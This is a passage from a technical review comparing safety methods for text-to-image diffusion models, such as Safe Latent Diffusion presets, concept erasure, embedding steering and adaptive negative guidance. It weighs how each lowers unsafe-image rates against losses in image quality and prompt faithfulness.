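AdvUnlearn erased all the nudity and raised FID by only 0.61, but its B-VQA score on the rewritten prompts fell by 64.5%. RECE erased 97.5% of the nudity, and its B-VQA score fell by 12.1%. AdvUnlearn's mean GenEval score fell by only 10.2%, so the size of its drop depends heavily on the test. GenEval includes single-object prompts, on which AdvUnlearn scored slightly higher than the unprotected model, but its score on two-object prompts fell by 43%.

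The results in Komaei Koma and colleagues show a loose trade-off between erasure and composition, though they describe it as consistent. ResAlign-u erased as much as AdvUnlearn at almost the same FID and lost about a sixth as much on the rewritten prompts. FMN erased only a third of the nudity but lost more on those prompts than UCE, which erased 93.5%.

The gentler methods look worse under stronger attacks. In Yousaf and colleagues' attacks, RECE produced nudity 18% of the time on average, compared with 0.4% for AdvUnlearn. Some of AdvUnlearn's damage may result from making it that robust, although DES and SAGE were nearly as robust with much smaller losses.

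The results for UCE and Receler also raise doubts about the proximal-concept test. Harmless phrases shifted by 13.5 and 13.8 in these two models, but the models lost only 1.8% and 4.0% on the rewritten prompts. The edited models differ because Vice and colleagues removed all seven I2P categories rather than nudity alone, but a shift of that size still doesn't show on its own that the pictures have become much less faithful.

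Some of the differences between categories in T2I-CompBench++ come from the scoring. Komaei Koma and colleagues call relations such as "holding" the most stable category, with an average fall of 6.6% compared with 29.4% for colour. Their score for the unprotected model, 0.308, matches the CLIP-based score in *Divide and Conquer*. EraseDiff's score fell by 97% for colour but only 36% for these relations, so the stability probably comes from the CLIP score rather than the models.

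Shape scores seemed to improve after several edits, rising by 18.5% for RECE. But the unprotected model scored only 0.326 on shape in this study, compared with 0.38 in the study by Yousaf and colleagues, where RECE scored slightly below the unprotected model. On GenEval's position prompts, the unprotected model scored 0.033, so a reported fall of 38.5% means a drop to 0.020.

EraseDiff's collapse gives a rough scale for the CLIP score. On harmless prompts from a separate test set, the collapsed model's cosine similarity was 0.140, compared with 0.247 for the unprotected model. If a nearly useless model still scores 0.140, the useful range is only about 0.11, and DES's drop of 0.01 is roughly a tenth of that range.

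Three methods appear in both studies, and RECE did the least damage in each. RECE lost 2.0% on TIFA and 5.1% on T2I-CompBench++, MACE lost 18.0% and 16.6%, and AdvUnlearn lost 17.3% and 36.6%. The size of the damage varied between the studies, even on the same test. MACE's mean GenEval score fell by 40.5% in one study and 15.9% in the other. AdvUnlearn's FID barely changed in the study by Komaei Koma and colleagues but rose by 20% in the one by Yousaf and colleagues. Together, the studies show that several ways of removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 also damage the images it generates from harmless prompts, that FID can miss much of this damage, and that strong erasure is possible without severe damage.

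There is little evidence on other models. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, SAGE lowered TIFA from 79.1 to 75.7, a larger loss than on version 1.4. The attack success rate with SAGE was 12.2%. Neither study tested a diffusion transformer. Qwen-Image and Z-Image have no CLIP text encoder, so it is unknown whether safety training would contract their embeddings in the same way.

Removing other unsafe content as well as nudity probably reduces prompt faithfulness further. Yousaf and colleagues also trained SAGE on prompts about violence and illegal activity and tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The CLIP score fell from 26.5 to 24.9. They report no TIFA score for this version, but in their nudity tests, the methods with CLIP scores just above and below 24.9 lost between 3% and 8% on TIFA.

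## Setting a fixed safety strength at generation time

Changing the strength of an edit to a model's weights usually means redoing the edit. With methods that act during generation, the operator can instead change the safety strength from one image to the next. The simplest policy is to use one value for every prompt. Safe Latent Diffusion has four published presets for this, from weak to very strong.

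### How Safe Latent Diffusion works

To the two noise predictions of ordinary guidance, Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third, for a text that lists unsafe concepts. Schramowski and colleagues used the same 20 terms for every prompt, including "violence", "nudity", "blood" and "weapons", and an operator can add or remove terms. The method subtracts a safety term inside the guidance formula:

guided prediction = unconditional + s × (conditional − unconditional − safety term)

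safety term = factor × (unsafe − unconditional)

The program calculates the factor separately for every number in the latent, so it can change one part of a picture and leave another alone. The factor depends on the difference between the conditional and unsafe predictions. If that difference is below a threshold λ, then:

factor = the smaller of 1 and (safety scale × |conditional − unsafe|)

Otherwise the factor is 0 and ordinary guidance applies. The threshold is meant to pick out the numbers that the prompt would push towards the unsafe concepts.

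The earlier guidance example had an unconditional prediction of 0.2, a conditional prediction of 0.3 and a guidance scale of 7.5, which gave 0.95. The table adds two possible unsafe predictions, 0.304 and 0.28, and uses the scale and threshold from each of the weak and strong presets.

| Conditional − unsafe | Safety scale | Threshold | Factor | Guided prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.004 | 200 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.326 |
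| −0.004 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 1 | 0.17 |
| +0.02 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| +0.02 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 1 | 0.35 |

In the first row, 200 × 0.004 gives a factor of 0.8. In the second, 2,000 × 0.004 would give 8, but the cap holds the factor at 1. A difference of +0.02 has no effect at a threshold of 0, but it is below 0.025, so the strong preset acts on it.

The published equation and the pseudocode in the appendix both have "max" where the rule above takes the smaller value. With "max", the factor in the second row would be 8 and the guided prediction would be −5.29, far outside the normal range. Schramowski and colleagues write that they clip the factor to avoid visible artefacts, and that a larger safety scale only sets more values to 1. Both statements fit a cap at 1 but not the printed formula, so "max" is almost certainly a slip.

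The cap also means that raising the safety scale has less effect than its range suggests. The factor reaches 1 once the two predictions differ by 1 divided by the scale, which is 0.005 at a scale of 200 and 0.0005 at 2,000. Raising the scale further changes the factor only for values on which the two predictions almost agree.

The threshold has no such limit. Raising it applies the safety term to more of the latent, which lowers the unsafe rate and changes the picture more. Schramowski and colleagues call it the most important setting and recommend values from 0 to 0.03. Oddly, the test depends on the sign of the difference. At a threshold of 0.025, the method acts on a difference of −0.1 but ignores one of +0.1, although the predictions are equally far apart in both cases.

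### Warm-up and momentum

The warm-up setting is the number of initial steps during which the program leaves out the safety term. A long warm-up lets the prompt determine the composition, so the method can then change only details. A short one removes more harmful content but can replace the whole scene. Schramowski and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 warm-up steps out of about 50, and never more than half.

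Momentum strengthens the safety term for numbers that it keeps pushing in the same direction:

safety term = factor × (unsafe − unconditional) + m × momentum

new momentum = β × momentum + (1 − β) × safety term

Here m sets how much momentum adds to the safety term, and β sets how slowly momentum changes. Momentum builds up during the warm-up, before the program applies the safety term. In the strong preset, m is 0.5, β is 0.7 and the warm-up lasts seven steps. If the first part of the safety term stays at 0.1, momentum reaches 0.136 by the end of the warm-up, and the first safety term applied is 0.168. Over the following steps, the safety term approaches 0.2, double its value without momentum. Momentum therefore makes up for some of the safety lost to a long warm-up. In the researchers' example pictures, values of m above 0.5 produced visible artefacts.

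In these formulas, Safe Latent Diffusion and a negative prompt both start from ordinary guidance and subtract a multiple of (unsafe − unconditional). At a guidance scale of 7.5, that multiple is 6.5 for a negative prompt and 7.5 for Safe Latent Diffusion with a factor of 1. With m at 0.5 and momentum fully built up, the multiple for Safe Latent Diffusion rises to 15. The same preset subtracts a larger multiple when a user raises the guidance scale.

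### The four presets

Schramowski and colleagues combined the settings into four presets because, as they put it, a professional artist and a four-year-old need different things.

| Preset | Warm-up steps | Safety scale | Threshold | m | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

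Max sets the warm-up, the safety scale and the threshold outside their recommended ranges. At a threshold of 1, almost every number in the latent passes the test, so the method no longer selects which parts of the picture to change.

The weak preset usually removes superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries. It may also suppress nudity in plainly pornographic images but leave it in an oil painting. In one example involving nudity, the medium preset produced a bikini, and the two stronger presets added progressively more clothing, up to something like a dress.

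The documentation for Hugging Face's Diffusers, a widely used software library, gives defaults of 1,000 for the safety scale, 10 for the warm-up and 0.01 for the threshold. These match the medium preset, so a study that reports using Safe Latent Diffusion without naming a setting may well have tested medium strength.

The next table gives the published results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The unsafe rate is measured on I2P prompts, and FID on COCO captions. The last two columns give the share of raters who judged the safer image better than or equal to the original.

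| Preset | Unsafe (%) | FID | CLIP distance | Quality, better or equal (%) | Match to prompt, better or equal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 14.43 | 0.75 | – | – |
| Weak | 29 | 15.81 | 0.75 | 63.7 | 60.9 |
| Medium | 19 | 16.90 | 0.75 | 62.4 | 59.5 |
| Strong | 13 | 18.28 | 0.76 | 63.1 | 59.6 |
| Max | 9 | 18.76 | 0.76 | 63.6 | 60.6 |

Each preset is safer than the one before but has a worse FID, so none dominates another on these two measures. A weighted sum of the two would never select Weak or Strong, because each lies above the straight line between its neighbors. At Strong's unsafe rate of 13%, the line between Medium and Max gives an FID of 18.02, while Strong has 18.28. Weak lies slightly above the line between no protection and Medium. A rule such as "the best FID with at most 15% unsafe" would select Strong. The gaps are small enough that a new sample of images might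 close them, but they show that this problem with weighted sums can arise in real settings.

Each preset changes several settings at once, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of any one setting. From Weak to Medium, the warm-up falls by a third, the safety scale rises fivefold, the threshold rises and momentum switches on. The paper illustrates the separate effects of warm-up, threshold and momentum with example pictures but gives no unsafe rate for any of them alone. An operator who wants something between two presets would need to test the settings separately.

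Schramowski and colleagues also used their list of unsafe terms as an ordinary negative prompt. They conclude that this works less well, but its unsafe rate was 18%, slightly lower than Medium's 19%. Only Strong and Max had clearly lower rates. They report no FID for the negative prompt, so its effect on fidelity is unknown. It also prevents users from using the negative prompt for other purposes they might want.

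The presets gave nearly the same results on Stable Diffusion 2.0, where the unsafe rate fell from 40% to 28%, 20%, 13% and 10%. That model has a different text encoder, and its developers had filtered sexual images out of the training data. Schramowski and colleagues report that combining filtering with Safe Latent Diffusion worked best. This holds for sexual prompts but not for the overall rate. On sexual prompts, Max left 5% of images unsafe on version 2.0 and 6% on version 1.4.

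A fixed preset can also lower the average rate of nudity without removing the differences between countries. The researchers generated 100 pictures for each of 50 countries from prompts such as "japanese body". Without protection, 35% of the pictures on average showed explicit nudity, but over 75% of those for Japan did. The strong preset lowered the average to about 9% and Japan's rate to 12%. Countries with higher rates without protection still tended to have higher rates with the preset (rank correlation 0.52).

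### Whether the presets cost image quality

Schramowski and colleagues claim in their abstract that Safe Latent Diffusion has no adverse effect on overall image quality or on how well images match their prompts. But FID rose with every preset, by 10, 17, 27 and 30%. They argue that FID doesn't always agree with what people prefer, and rely on their user study instead.

In the study, three paid workers judged each of 2,000 image pairs per preset, and could choose either image or say that they were indifferent. The published percentages count indifferent answers in favour of the safer image. The paper's appendix shows that as the strength increased, raters moved from indifference towards preferring the safer images, while the share who preferred the original stayed near 37%.

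Schramowski and colleagues suspect that raters liked the stronger presets because the pictures showed more positive feeling, such as happy pets. If so, the result supports the claim about quality but weakens the claim that the pictures stayed the same. DrawBench prompts are mostly harmless, so making a requested dog noticeably happier is a semantic disruption, even if the picture is pleasant.

The CLIP distance rises only from 0.75 to 0.76, but two decimal places are too few to show whether the loss is large enough to matter. The distance is presumably 1 minus the cosine similarity, so the cosine could have fallen by almost nothing or by nearly 0.02. In the tests by Yousaf and colleagues described earlier, a 0.01 drop in the cosine under the medium preset came with a 3% drop in the question-based TIFA score.

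The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in the abstract. Raters mostly found individual images no worse, but images for harmless prompts changed more with each stronger preset. Schramowski and colleagues partly acknowledge this, saying that the Max preset probably conflicts with their aim of keeping changes minimal. They suggest combining Max with an output filter for sensitive uses, such as products for children.

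### Mixing two generations

Safe Latent Diffusion pushes the latent away from a list of harms without specifying what should replace them. The dual latent method of Vice and colleagues supplies a replacement by mixing in the latents of a second generation, which follows a fixed safe phrase:

mixed latent = user weight × user's latent + safe weight × safe latent

In the tests, the two weights add up to 1, so a safe weight of 0.95 leaves 0.05 for the user's prompt. A second setting, the context threshold, determines when the method switches between mixing and a single generation. At each step, the program calculates the cosine similarity between the mixed latent and the starting noise, which starts at 1 and falls as the picture takes shape. The main experiments switch at a similarity of 0.95, which occurs early in the process. Running two generations takes longer, and the added time depends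 on how many steps the program spends mixing.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of the switch. In the printed rule, the program mixes the latents while the similarity is at or above the threshold, then continues with the user's prompt alone. According to one caption, however, the early steps keep the overall scene and the later steps remove unsafe content. The supplement to the published version repeats the printed rule unchanged.

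Vice and colleagues report an experiment in that supplement that helps decide between them. They varied the threshold at a safe weight of 0.75, using 100 I2P prompts per category.

| Context threshold | Unsafe, SD 1.4 (%) | Unsafe, SD 2.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 49.9 | 48.0 |
| 0.55 | 49.7 | 49.4 |
| 0.65 | 46.9 | 47.4 |
| 0.75 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| 0.85 | 42.0 | 42.6 |
| 0.95 | 34.9 | 32.4 |

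The supplement lists an unsafe rate of 39.4% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 at a threshold of 0.75, but the seven category rates in the same row average 43.7%. The listed figure would make 0.75 look safer than 0.85. With 43.7% instead, the unsafe rate falls steadily as the threshold rises.

The method had practically no effect at a threshold of 0.55, the lowest similarity the researchers observed at the end of generation. Under the printed rule, a low threshold should instead be the safest choice, because the program would keep mixing in the safe phrase for almost the whole process. The result fits a program that follows the user's prompt until the switch and mixes in the safe phrase only afterwards. It also fits the explanation from Vice and colleagues, who write that at low thresholds most of the visible scene already exists before the safety measure can act.

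In measurements, a higher threshold gives the safe phrase more influence, much like a shorter warm-up in Safe Latent Diffusion. An operator who followed the printed rule and lowered the threshold to make the model safer would in effect switch the method off.

### What the safe weight does

The main experiments kept the threshold at 0.95 and varied the safe weight. Both measures in the table come from I2P prompts.

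| Safe weight | Unsafe, SD 1.4 (%) | FID, SD 1.4 | Unsafe, SD 2.1 (%) | FID, SD 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 46.5 | 36.9 | 45.4 |
| 0.75 | 35.5 | 45.0 | 29.4 | 46.4 |
| 0.85 | 31.9 | 43.4 | 21.9 | 54.0 |
| 0.95 | 12.8 | 57.1 | 11.9 | 78.3 |

Equal steps in the safe weight have unequal effects. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, raising the weight from 0.75 to 0.85 lowered the unsafe rate by 3.6 percentage points, and raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 lowered the rate by 19.1. The ratio of the safe weight to the prompt weight helps explain this. The safe phrase counts 3 times as much as the user's prompt at 0.75, 5.7 times at 0.85 and 19 times at 0.95. Most useful weights probably lie between 0.85 and 0.95, but Vice and colleagues tested no weights between those two values.

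The same weight also affects the two models differently. At 0.95, the unsafe rate fell by 74% on version 1.4 and 68% on version 2.1, but FID rose by 23% on version 1.4 and 72% on version 2.1. FID is an awkward measure for I2P prompts, as explained earlier, but a 72% rise is hard to dismiss. Vice and colleagues warn that each model may need its own weight and threshold.

The averages also hide a failure that shows up in the unsafe rates by category. The next table gives these rates for Stable Diffusion 2.1, with the ViSU prompts in the last two columns.

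| Category | I2P, none (%) | I2P, 0.75 (%) | I2P, 0.85 (%) | I2P, 0.95 (%) | ViSU, none (%) | ViSU, 0.95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 42.7 | 27.0 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 30.3 | 23.0 |
| Harassment | 39.0 | 26.2 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 19.9 | 35.6 |
| Violence | 41.9 | 32.1 | 25.1 | 9.0 | 35.5 | 7.9 |
| Self-harm | 42.0 | 24.3 | 17.6 | 2.3 | 26.9 | 1.5 |
| Sexual | 26.5 | 35.9 | 24.1 | 10.3 | 22.3 | 7.1 |
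| Shocking | 51.6 | 30.8 | 17.2 | 1.2 | 31.6 | 1.7 |
| Illegal activity | 37.7 | 26.7 | 17.8 | 10.2 | 27.7 | 8.5 |

As the safe weight rises, the overall rate falls from 29.4% to 11.9%, but the harassment rate increases from 26.2% to 34.0%. On ViSU, the rate at a safe weight of 0.95 is well above the published rate for the unprotected model.

This seems to be because the unsafe rate at a weight of 0.95 depends almost entirely on the safe phrase and very little on the user's prompt. The two prompt sets are very different, and without protection their unsafe rates differ by between 4 and 20 points in each category. In the two columns for 0.95, the gap is at most about 3 points. For harassment, the safe phrase is "showing a respectful interaction". If the classifiers flag about a third of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.1 produces from that phrase, putting more weight on it will bring the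 rate towards a third. For shocking prompts, the phrase is "a beautiful natural scene", and the classifiers seldom flag landscapes.

An operator could check this with little effort by generating pictures from each safe phrase alone and running the same classifiers on them. The share flagged would estimate the unsafe rate that the method approaches at high weights. If that rate is high, a better phrase would help more than a higher weight. Some flags may be false alarms, so a person should look at the pictures before replacing the phrase.

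If the unsafe rate stays low whatever the prompt, much of the picture probably doesn't depend on the prompt either. Vice and colleagues show examples that keep the scene but replace a gun with something like a rabbit and blood with red fabric. However, they made those pictures at a weight of 0.75, while their best safety results come from a weight of 0.95.

### Steering newer models

Neither study covers a diffusion transformer. Safe Latent Diffusion also relies on classifier-free guidance, which fast distilled models usually run without. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) tested a method that avoids this dependence by changing the text embedding before the image model uses it. Several of them had also worked on Safe-CLIP.

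They start with a language model and 1,000 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair describe nearly the same scene, but one is safe and the other is unsafe. In one pair, the safe prompt describes a man lying still on a pavement, and the unsafe prompt describes a bloodied corpse in the same place. They average the differences between the model's internal representations of the safe and unsafe prompts to get a direction from unsafe to safe.

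An image model's text encoder uses different numbers, so the researchers also fit a mapping between the two sets of representations. They fit it on about 27,000 harmless texts, which means that they need no unsafe examples for the image model. They then rescale the direction to suit the typical size of embeddings in the new encoder, and add it to the embedding of every token:

new embedding = old embedding + α × safety direction

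The safety weight α is 0 for the unprotected model, and higher values push harder towards safe content. The table shows results with Llama 3.1 as the language model and two of the three mappings the researchers tested. The rotation mapping preserves the geometry of the original representations as far as possible, and the linear mapping can also stretch them. The random rows use an arbitrary direction for comparison. Unsafe rates are measured on I2P, and CLIP similarity and FID are measured on 5,000 harmless captions.

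| Model and α | Direction | Unsafe (%) | CLIP similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, α = 5 | None | 30.7 | 0.319 | 29.2 |
| | Linear | 11.0 | 0.306 | 35.5 |
| | Rotation | 3.8 | 0.308 | 34.4 |
| | Random | 28.1 | 0.313 | 31.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev, α = 5 | None | 28.6 | 0.309 | 34.5 |
| | Linear | 12.4 | 0.297 | 42.4 |
| | Rotation | 3.5 | 0.284 | 49.1 |
| | Random | 29.9 | 0.306 | 36.6 |
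| Qwen-Image, α = 5 | None | 38.4 | 0.332 | 31.5 |
| | Linear | 17.1 | 0.319 | 33.9 |
| | Rotation | 8.7 | 0.297 | 43.1 |
| | Random | 22.2 | 0.279 | 42.1 |
| Z-Image-Turbo, α = 3 | None | 30.4 | 0.319 | 31.7 |
| | Linear | 10.5 | 0.287 | 42.2 |
| | Rotation | 0.2 | 0.249 | 73.5 |
| | Random | 17.1 | 0.274 | 45.8 |

With the linear mapping, the unsafe rate fell by about 20 percentage points on both FLUX.1-schnell and Z-Image-Turbo. This reduction required an α of 5 on FLUX.1-schnell, where CLIP similarity fell by 0.013, but only 3 on Z-Image-Turbo, where it fell by 0.032, about two and a half times as much. Poppi and colleagues describe Z-Image as the more sensitive model and tested it only up to an α of 4, compared with 7 for the others.

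The rescaling step was meant to make α comparable between models, and it helps. Without it, steering on FLUX.1-schnell was weaker and less consistent. But it only matches the length of the safety direction to the typical length of a harmless embedding. It doesn't account for how strongly each image model reacts to a shift of that length, which seems to vary a great deal.

The cause of Z-Image's sensitivity is unclear. The researchers steer only one of FLUX.1's two text encoders, which could soften the effect, but Qwen-Image has a single text encoder and also lost just 0.013 in CLIP similarity with the linear mapping. The number of steps could also be the cause, because the researchers ran Z-Image-Turbo with four instead of the eight it was built for.

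Even on one model, α alone doesn't determine the safety strength. The linear and rotation mappings give directions of the same length, but at the same α the rotation mapping left far fewer unsafe pictures. On FLUX.1-schnell, the rotation mapping did better than the linear mapping on all three measures. On Z-Image-Turbo, it nearly eliminated unsafe pictures but more than doubled FID. The strength also depends on which model the direction comes from. With the linear mapping on FLUX.1-schnell, 15.0% of pictures were unsafe using a direction from Qwen3.5, compared with 11.0% using one from Llama.

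Pushing the embedding in a random direction changed little on the two FLUX.1 models, but on Z-Image-Turbo it cut the unsafe rate from 30.4% to 17.1% and sharply lowered CLIP similarity. Random damage to the embedding evidently makes harmful pictures less recognisable along with everything else, so some of the gain from real safety directions may have the same cause. The linear mapping did better than the random push on both safety and faithfulness, which shows that its direction carries information about harm. The rotation result on Z-Image-Turbo is harder to defend because its CLIP similarity is far below that of the random push.

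Poppi and colleagues also made a direction from the names of their six harm categories, a rough counterpart to the list in Safe Latent Diffusion, but it worked less reliably. It lowered the unsafe rate to 14.9% on FLUX.1-schnell, but on Qwen-Image the rate rose slightly, from 38.4% to 40.7%.

The researchers tested nine combinations of language model and mapping on each of the four image models, and in all 36 cases CLIP similarity fell and FID rose. These results contradict the abstract's claim that the safety gains don't reduce generation quality. The limitations section is more accurate, because the researchers acknowledge there that a high α can damage faithfulness, quality and legitimate content.

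The safety gains did hold on a harder test of 1,000 prompts from MMA-Diffusion, a set of attacks on image models. With the same values of α as before, the linear mapping lowered the unsafe rate from 27.9% to 6.4% on FLUX.1-schnell and from 39.9% to 5.4% on Z-Image-Turbo.

Poppi and colleagues also replaced the single direction with a separate one for each category of harm. On FLUX.1-schnell, using only the direction for the prompt's category lowered the unsafe rate and kept CLIP similarity about the same. Averaging all the directions with equal weights helped less. For the better result, the researchers took each prompt's category from the I2P labels, but a deployed system would have to infer the category from the prompt.

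## Varying the safety strength with the prompt and the image

A fixed safety strength applies equally to harmless prompts, which need no intervention, and to prompts written to get past the safety measure. In *Concept Removal Guidance*, Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary negative prompt against nudity did badly on both. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, NudeNet still detected nudity in an average of 32% of pictures across three sets of attack prompts. On 1,000 harmless COCO captions, the same negative prompt gave an FID of 51.7 against the unprotected model's own pictures. Small samples inflate FID, but unchanged pictures would have scored 0.

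A safety measure can instead adjust to evidence of harm in the prompt, the partly generated image or the finished image. It can also limit its action to one category of harm or one region of the image. All of these need some kind of detector, so the safety measure inherits the detector's errors.

According to *When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), SAFREE measures how closely the prompt's embedding matches those of harmful words. If the match is strong, it removes the part of the embedding that lies along the harmful directions. For example, if the harmful direction lies along the first axis, an embedding of (3, 4) would become (0, 4).

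In the test by Choi and colleagues, SAFREE had a CLIP score of 31.1 on harmless captions, the same as the unprotected model. But its FID was 55.8, so the pictures had changed at least as much as under the negative prompt, in ways that barely affect the CLIP score. On the attack prompts, 47% of pictures were still unsafe.

### Estimating the concept's presence at each step

Concept Removal Guidance uses the image model itself as the detector. At each step, the network makes its usual predictions with and without the prompt, plus a third for a negative prompt, such as a list of words for nudity. The method then compares two squared distances:

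evidence = ‖conditional − unconditional‖² − ‖conditional − negative‖²

The evidence is positive when the prediction for the user's prompt is closer to the negative prediction than to the unconditional one. In the earlier one-number example, the conditional prediction was 0.3 and the unconditional one was 0.2. A negative prediction of 0.28 gives evidence of 0.01 − 0.0004 = 0.0096, so the concept seems to be present. A negative prediction of 0.1 gives 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03, so the concept seems to be absent.

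The presence estimate adds the current step's evidence, multiplied by k/2, to a weighted average of the evidence from earlier steps. The current step gets a separate weight because the model can use it to predict roughly what the finished picture will look like. On the hardest set of attack prompts, raising k from 2 to 16 reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 39% to 16%.

If the presence estimate is at or below a threshold τ, the method changes nothing. Above it, the method subtracts a multiple of the negative direction:

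new prediction = conditional − λ × strength × (negative − unconditional)

strength = (presence − τ) / (k × ‖negative − unconditional‖²)

When the scale λ is 1, this is the smallest change that lowers the estimate to the threshold. Choi and colleagues found that a larger scale resists attacks better, and used 1.8. Suppose the estimate is 50 and the threshold is 30. A scale of 1 lowers the estimate to 30, while 1.8 lowers it by 1.8 × 20 = 36, to 14.

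An earlier method, Dynamic Negative Guidance, estimates the probability p that the concept is present and sets the strength in proportion to p/(1 − p). This ratio is 1 when p is 0.5, 9 when p is 0.9 and 99 when p is 0.99, so small errors in a confident estimate greatly change the strength. Concept Removal Guidance avoids this because its strength rises linearly with the presence estimate.

The table compares settings on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The unsafe rate is the average over the three sets of attack prompts, and the other two columns come from harmless captions.

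| Method | Threshold | Scale | Unsafe (%) | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 81.9 | 31.10 | – |
| Static negative prompt | – | – | 32.5 | 30.49 | 51.7 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, default | – | – | 18.2 | 30.79 | 56.0 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, stronger | – | – | 9.2 | 30.53 | 57.3 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 45 | 1.8 | 10.8 | 30.99 | 31.2 |
| | 30 | 1.4 | 22.6 | 31.04 | 32.5 |
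| | 30 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 30.85 | 36.1 |
| | 30 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 30.49 | 40.4 |
| | 15 | 1.8 | 7.0 | 30.67 | 42.5 |
| | 0 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 30.42 | 52.1 |

Choi and colleagues plot CLIP score against the unsafe rate and report that Concept Removal Guidance achieves a better trade-off than the other two methods. In the table, the static negative prompt left 32.5% of pictures unsafe and Concept Removal Guidance left 4.6%, both at a CLIP score of 30.49.

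At a threshold of 0, harmless pictures changed about as much as under the static prompt, but the unsafe rate was far lower. The varying strength therefore seems to account for most of the safety gain, and the threshold for most of the protection of harmless pictures. To reduce side effects, raising the threshold is a better first step than lowering the scale. Raising the threshold from its default to 45 increased the unsafe rate by 2.5 points, while lowering the scale to 1.4 increased it by 14 points for a similar improvement in CLIP score and FID.

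Concept Removal Guidance loses almost all of its FID advantage over the static prompt on newer models. Both scored 44.8 on SDXL, and on Stable Diffusion 3 the scores were 35.5 for Concept Removal Guidance and 35.8 for the static prompt. Concept Removal Guidance was still safer, with unsafe rates of about 5% on SDXL and 6% on Stable Diffusion 3, compared with about 14% for the static prompt on each. A threshold of 0 may explain the lost FID advantage on Stable Diffusion 3, but the threshold on SDXL was 75. Violence was harder to suppress than nudity. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, 25% to 30% of images from violent attack prompts were still unsafe with Concept Removal Guidance, compared with 63% to 76% with the static prompt.

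### Writing the negative prompt during generation

A negative prompt written in advance may miss unwanted content that appears in the image or list content that doesn't. *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models* (Chang, Kim and Choi, 2025) uses a vision-language model to write the negative prompt during generation. At ten of the 50 steps, most of them early, the program predicts the finished image and passes it to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lists any unwanted content. That list serves as the negative prompt until the next query. It can be as specific as "buttocks", and it can change once the content has gone.

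The researchers compared this method with a static negative prompt and with SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The unsafe rates below are averages over three sets of attack prompts, and the CLIP score and FID were measured on 100 harmless captions.

| Method | Negative scale | Unsafe (%) | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.2 | 0.312 | – |
| Static | 7.5 | 23.4 | 0.313 | 107.3 |
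| Static | 15 | 3.4 | 0.296 | 136.1 |
| Static | 20 | 1.1 | 0.277 | 152.5 |
| Dynamic | 7.5 | 43.4 | 0.312 | 8.0 |
| Dynamic | 15 | 13.6 | 0.311 | 12.9 |
| Dynamic | 20 | 7.0 | 0.311 | 15.3 |
| Dynamic | 25 | 6.5 | 0.311 | 15.1 |
| SAFREE | – | 35.2 | 0.315 | 104.3 |

Chang and colleagues don't name the reference images for their FID, but they report no FID for the unprotected model, which suggests that its pictures were the reference. If so, the values of 8 and 107 are on the same scale despite the large gap between them. FID on 100 pictures is very high for any two sets of different pictures, however good both are. A value of 8 is possible only if most of the pictures hardly changed, presumably because the vision-language model found nothing to remove.

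The later study by Choi and colleagues supports this reading. With the same model and sampler but 1,000 captions, SAFREE had an FID of 43.3 and a static negative prompt 45.5. Both values were much lower than before, but the two methods were again close. The static prompt's FID of 107 is therefore evidence that the pictures changed, but not that they got worse. The rise to 153 is more worrying because the CLIP score also fell by 12%.

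In Chang and colleagues' results, the static prompt at a scale of 15 had a lower unsafe rate than every dynamic setting on all three sets of attack prompts, and SAFREE had the highest CLIP score. These results contradict their claim that at least one dynamic setting dominates every static one, and that SAFREE is dominated too. The differences in CLIP score between SAFREE and the dynamic settings are small enough to be chance on 100 captions, but the static prompt's safety lead is harder to attribute to chance. The dynamic version protects harmless prompts far better but misses more harm.

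### Steering away from one category of harm

The methods so far vary how strongly they steer generation away from unsafe content, but the direction of steering also matters. Safe Latent Diffusion, for example, uses the same list of unsafe terms for every prompt. Xiang and colleagues tested this method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with lists for single categories and for several at once.

| Categories in the list | Unsafe, sexual prompts (%) | Unsafe, violent prompts (%) |
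|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 |
| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 |
| All seven | 48.8 | 13.6 |

The matching list worked best in both columns, and the full list did much worse on sexual prompts. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to "harmful conflicts", in which the directions away from each category of harm partly cancel when combined. Steering away from hate can even steer towards nudity, which would explain the rise from 67.2% to 72.4%.

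Cancellation can't be the whole explanation, because on violent prompts the list with both hate and sexual content did better than either category alone. Another possibility is dilution, since each term influences the embedding less in a long list than in a short one. Either way, adding categories to a list can weaken protection against those already on it.

Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG) calculates a separate direction for each harmful category at every step and compares it with the direction in which the prompt is steering the image. It then runs Safe Latent Diffusion with only the category that has the highest cosine similarity, so the category can change from step to step. The unsafe rate fell from 12.7% to 10.2% on I2P and from 25.2% to 9.8% on T2VSafetyBench, whose prompts were originally written for video models.

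Asking GPT-4o to choose the category before generation achieved most of the second gain, with a rate of 12.3%. But on a third set of prompts it raised the rate from 15.7% to 20.1%, while CASG lowered it to 9.8%. Xiang and colleagues attribute the increase to misclassified prompts and to the category staying fixed during generation.

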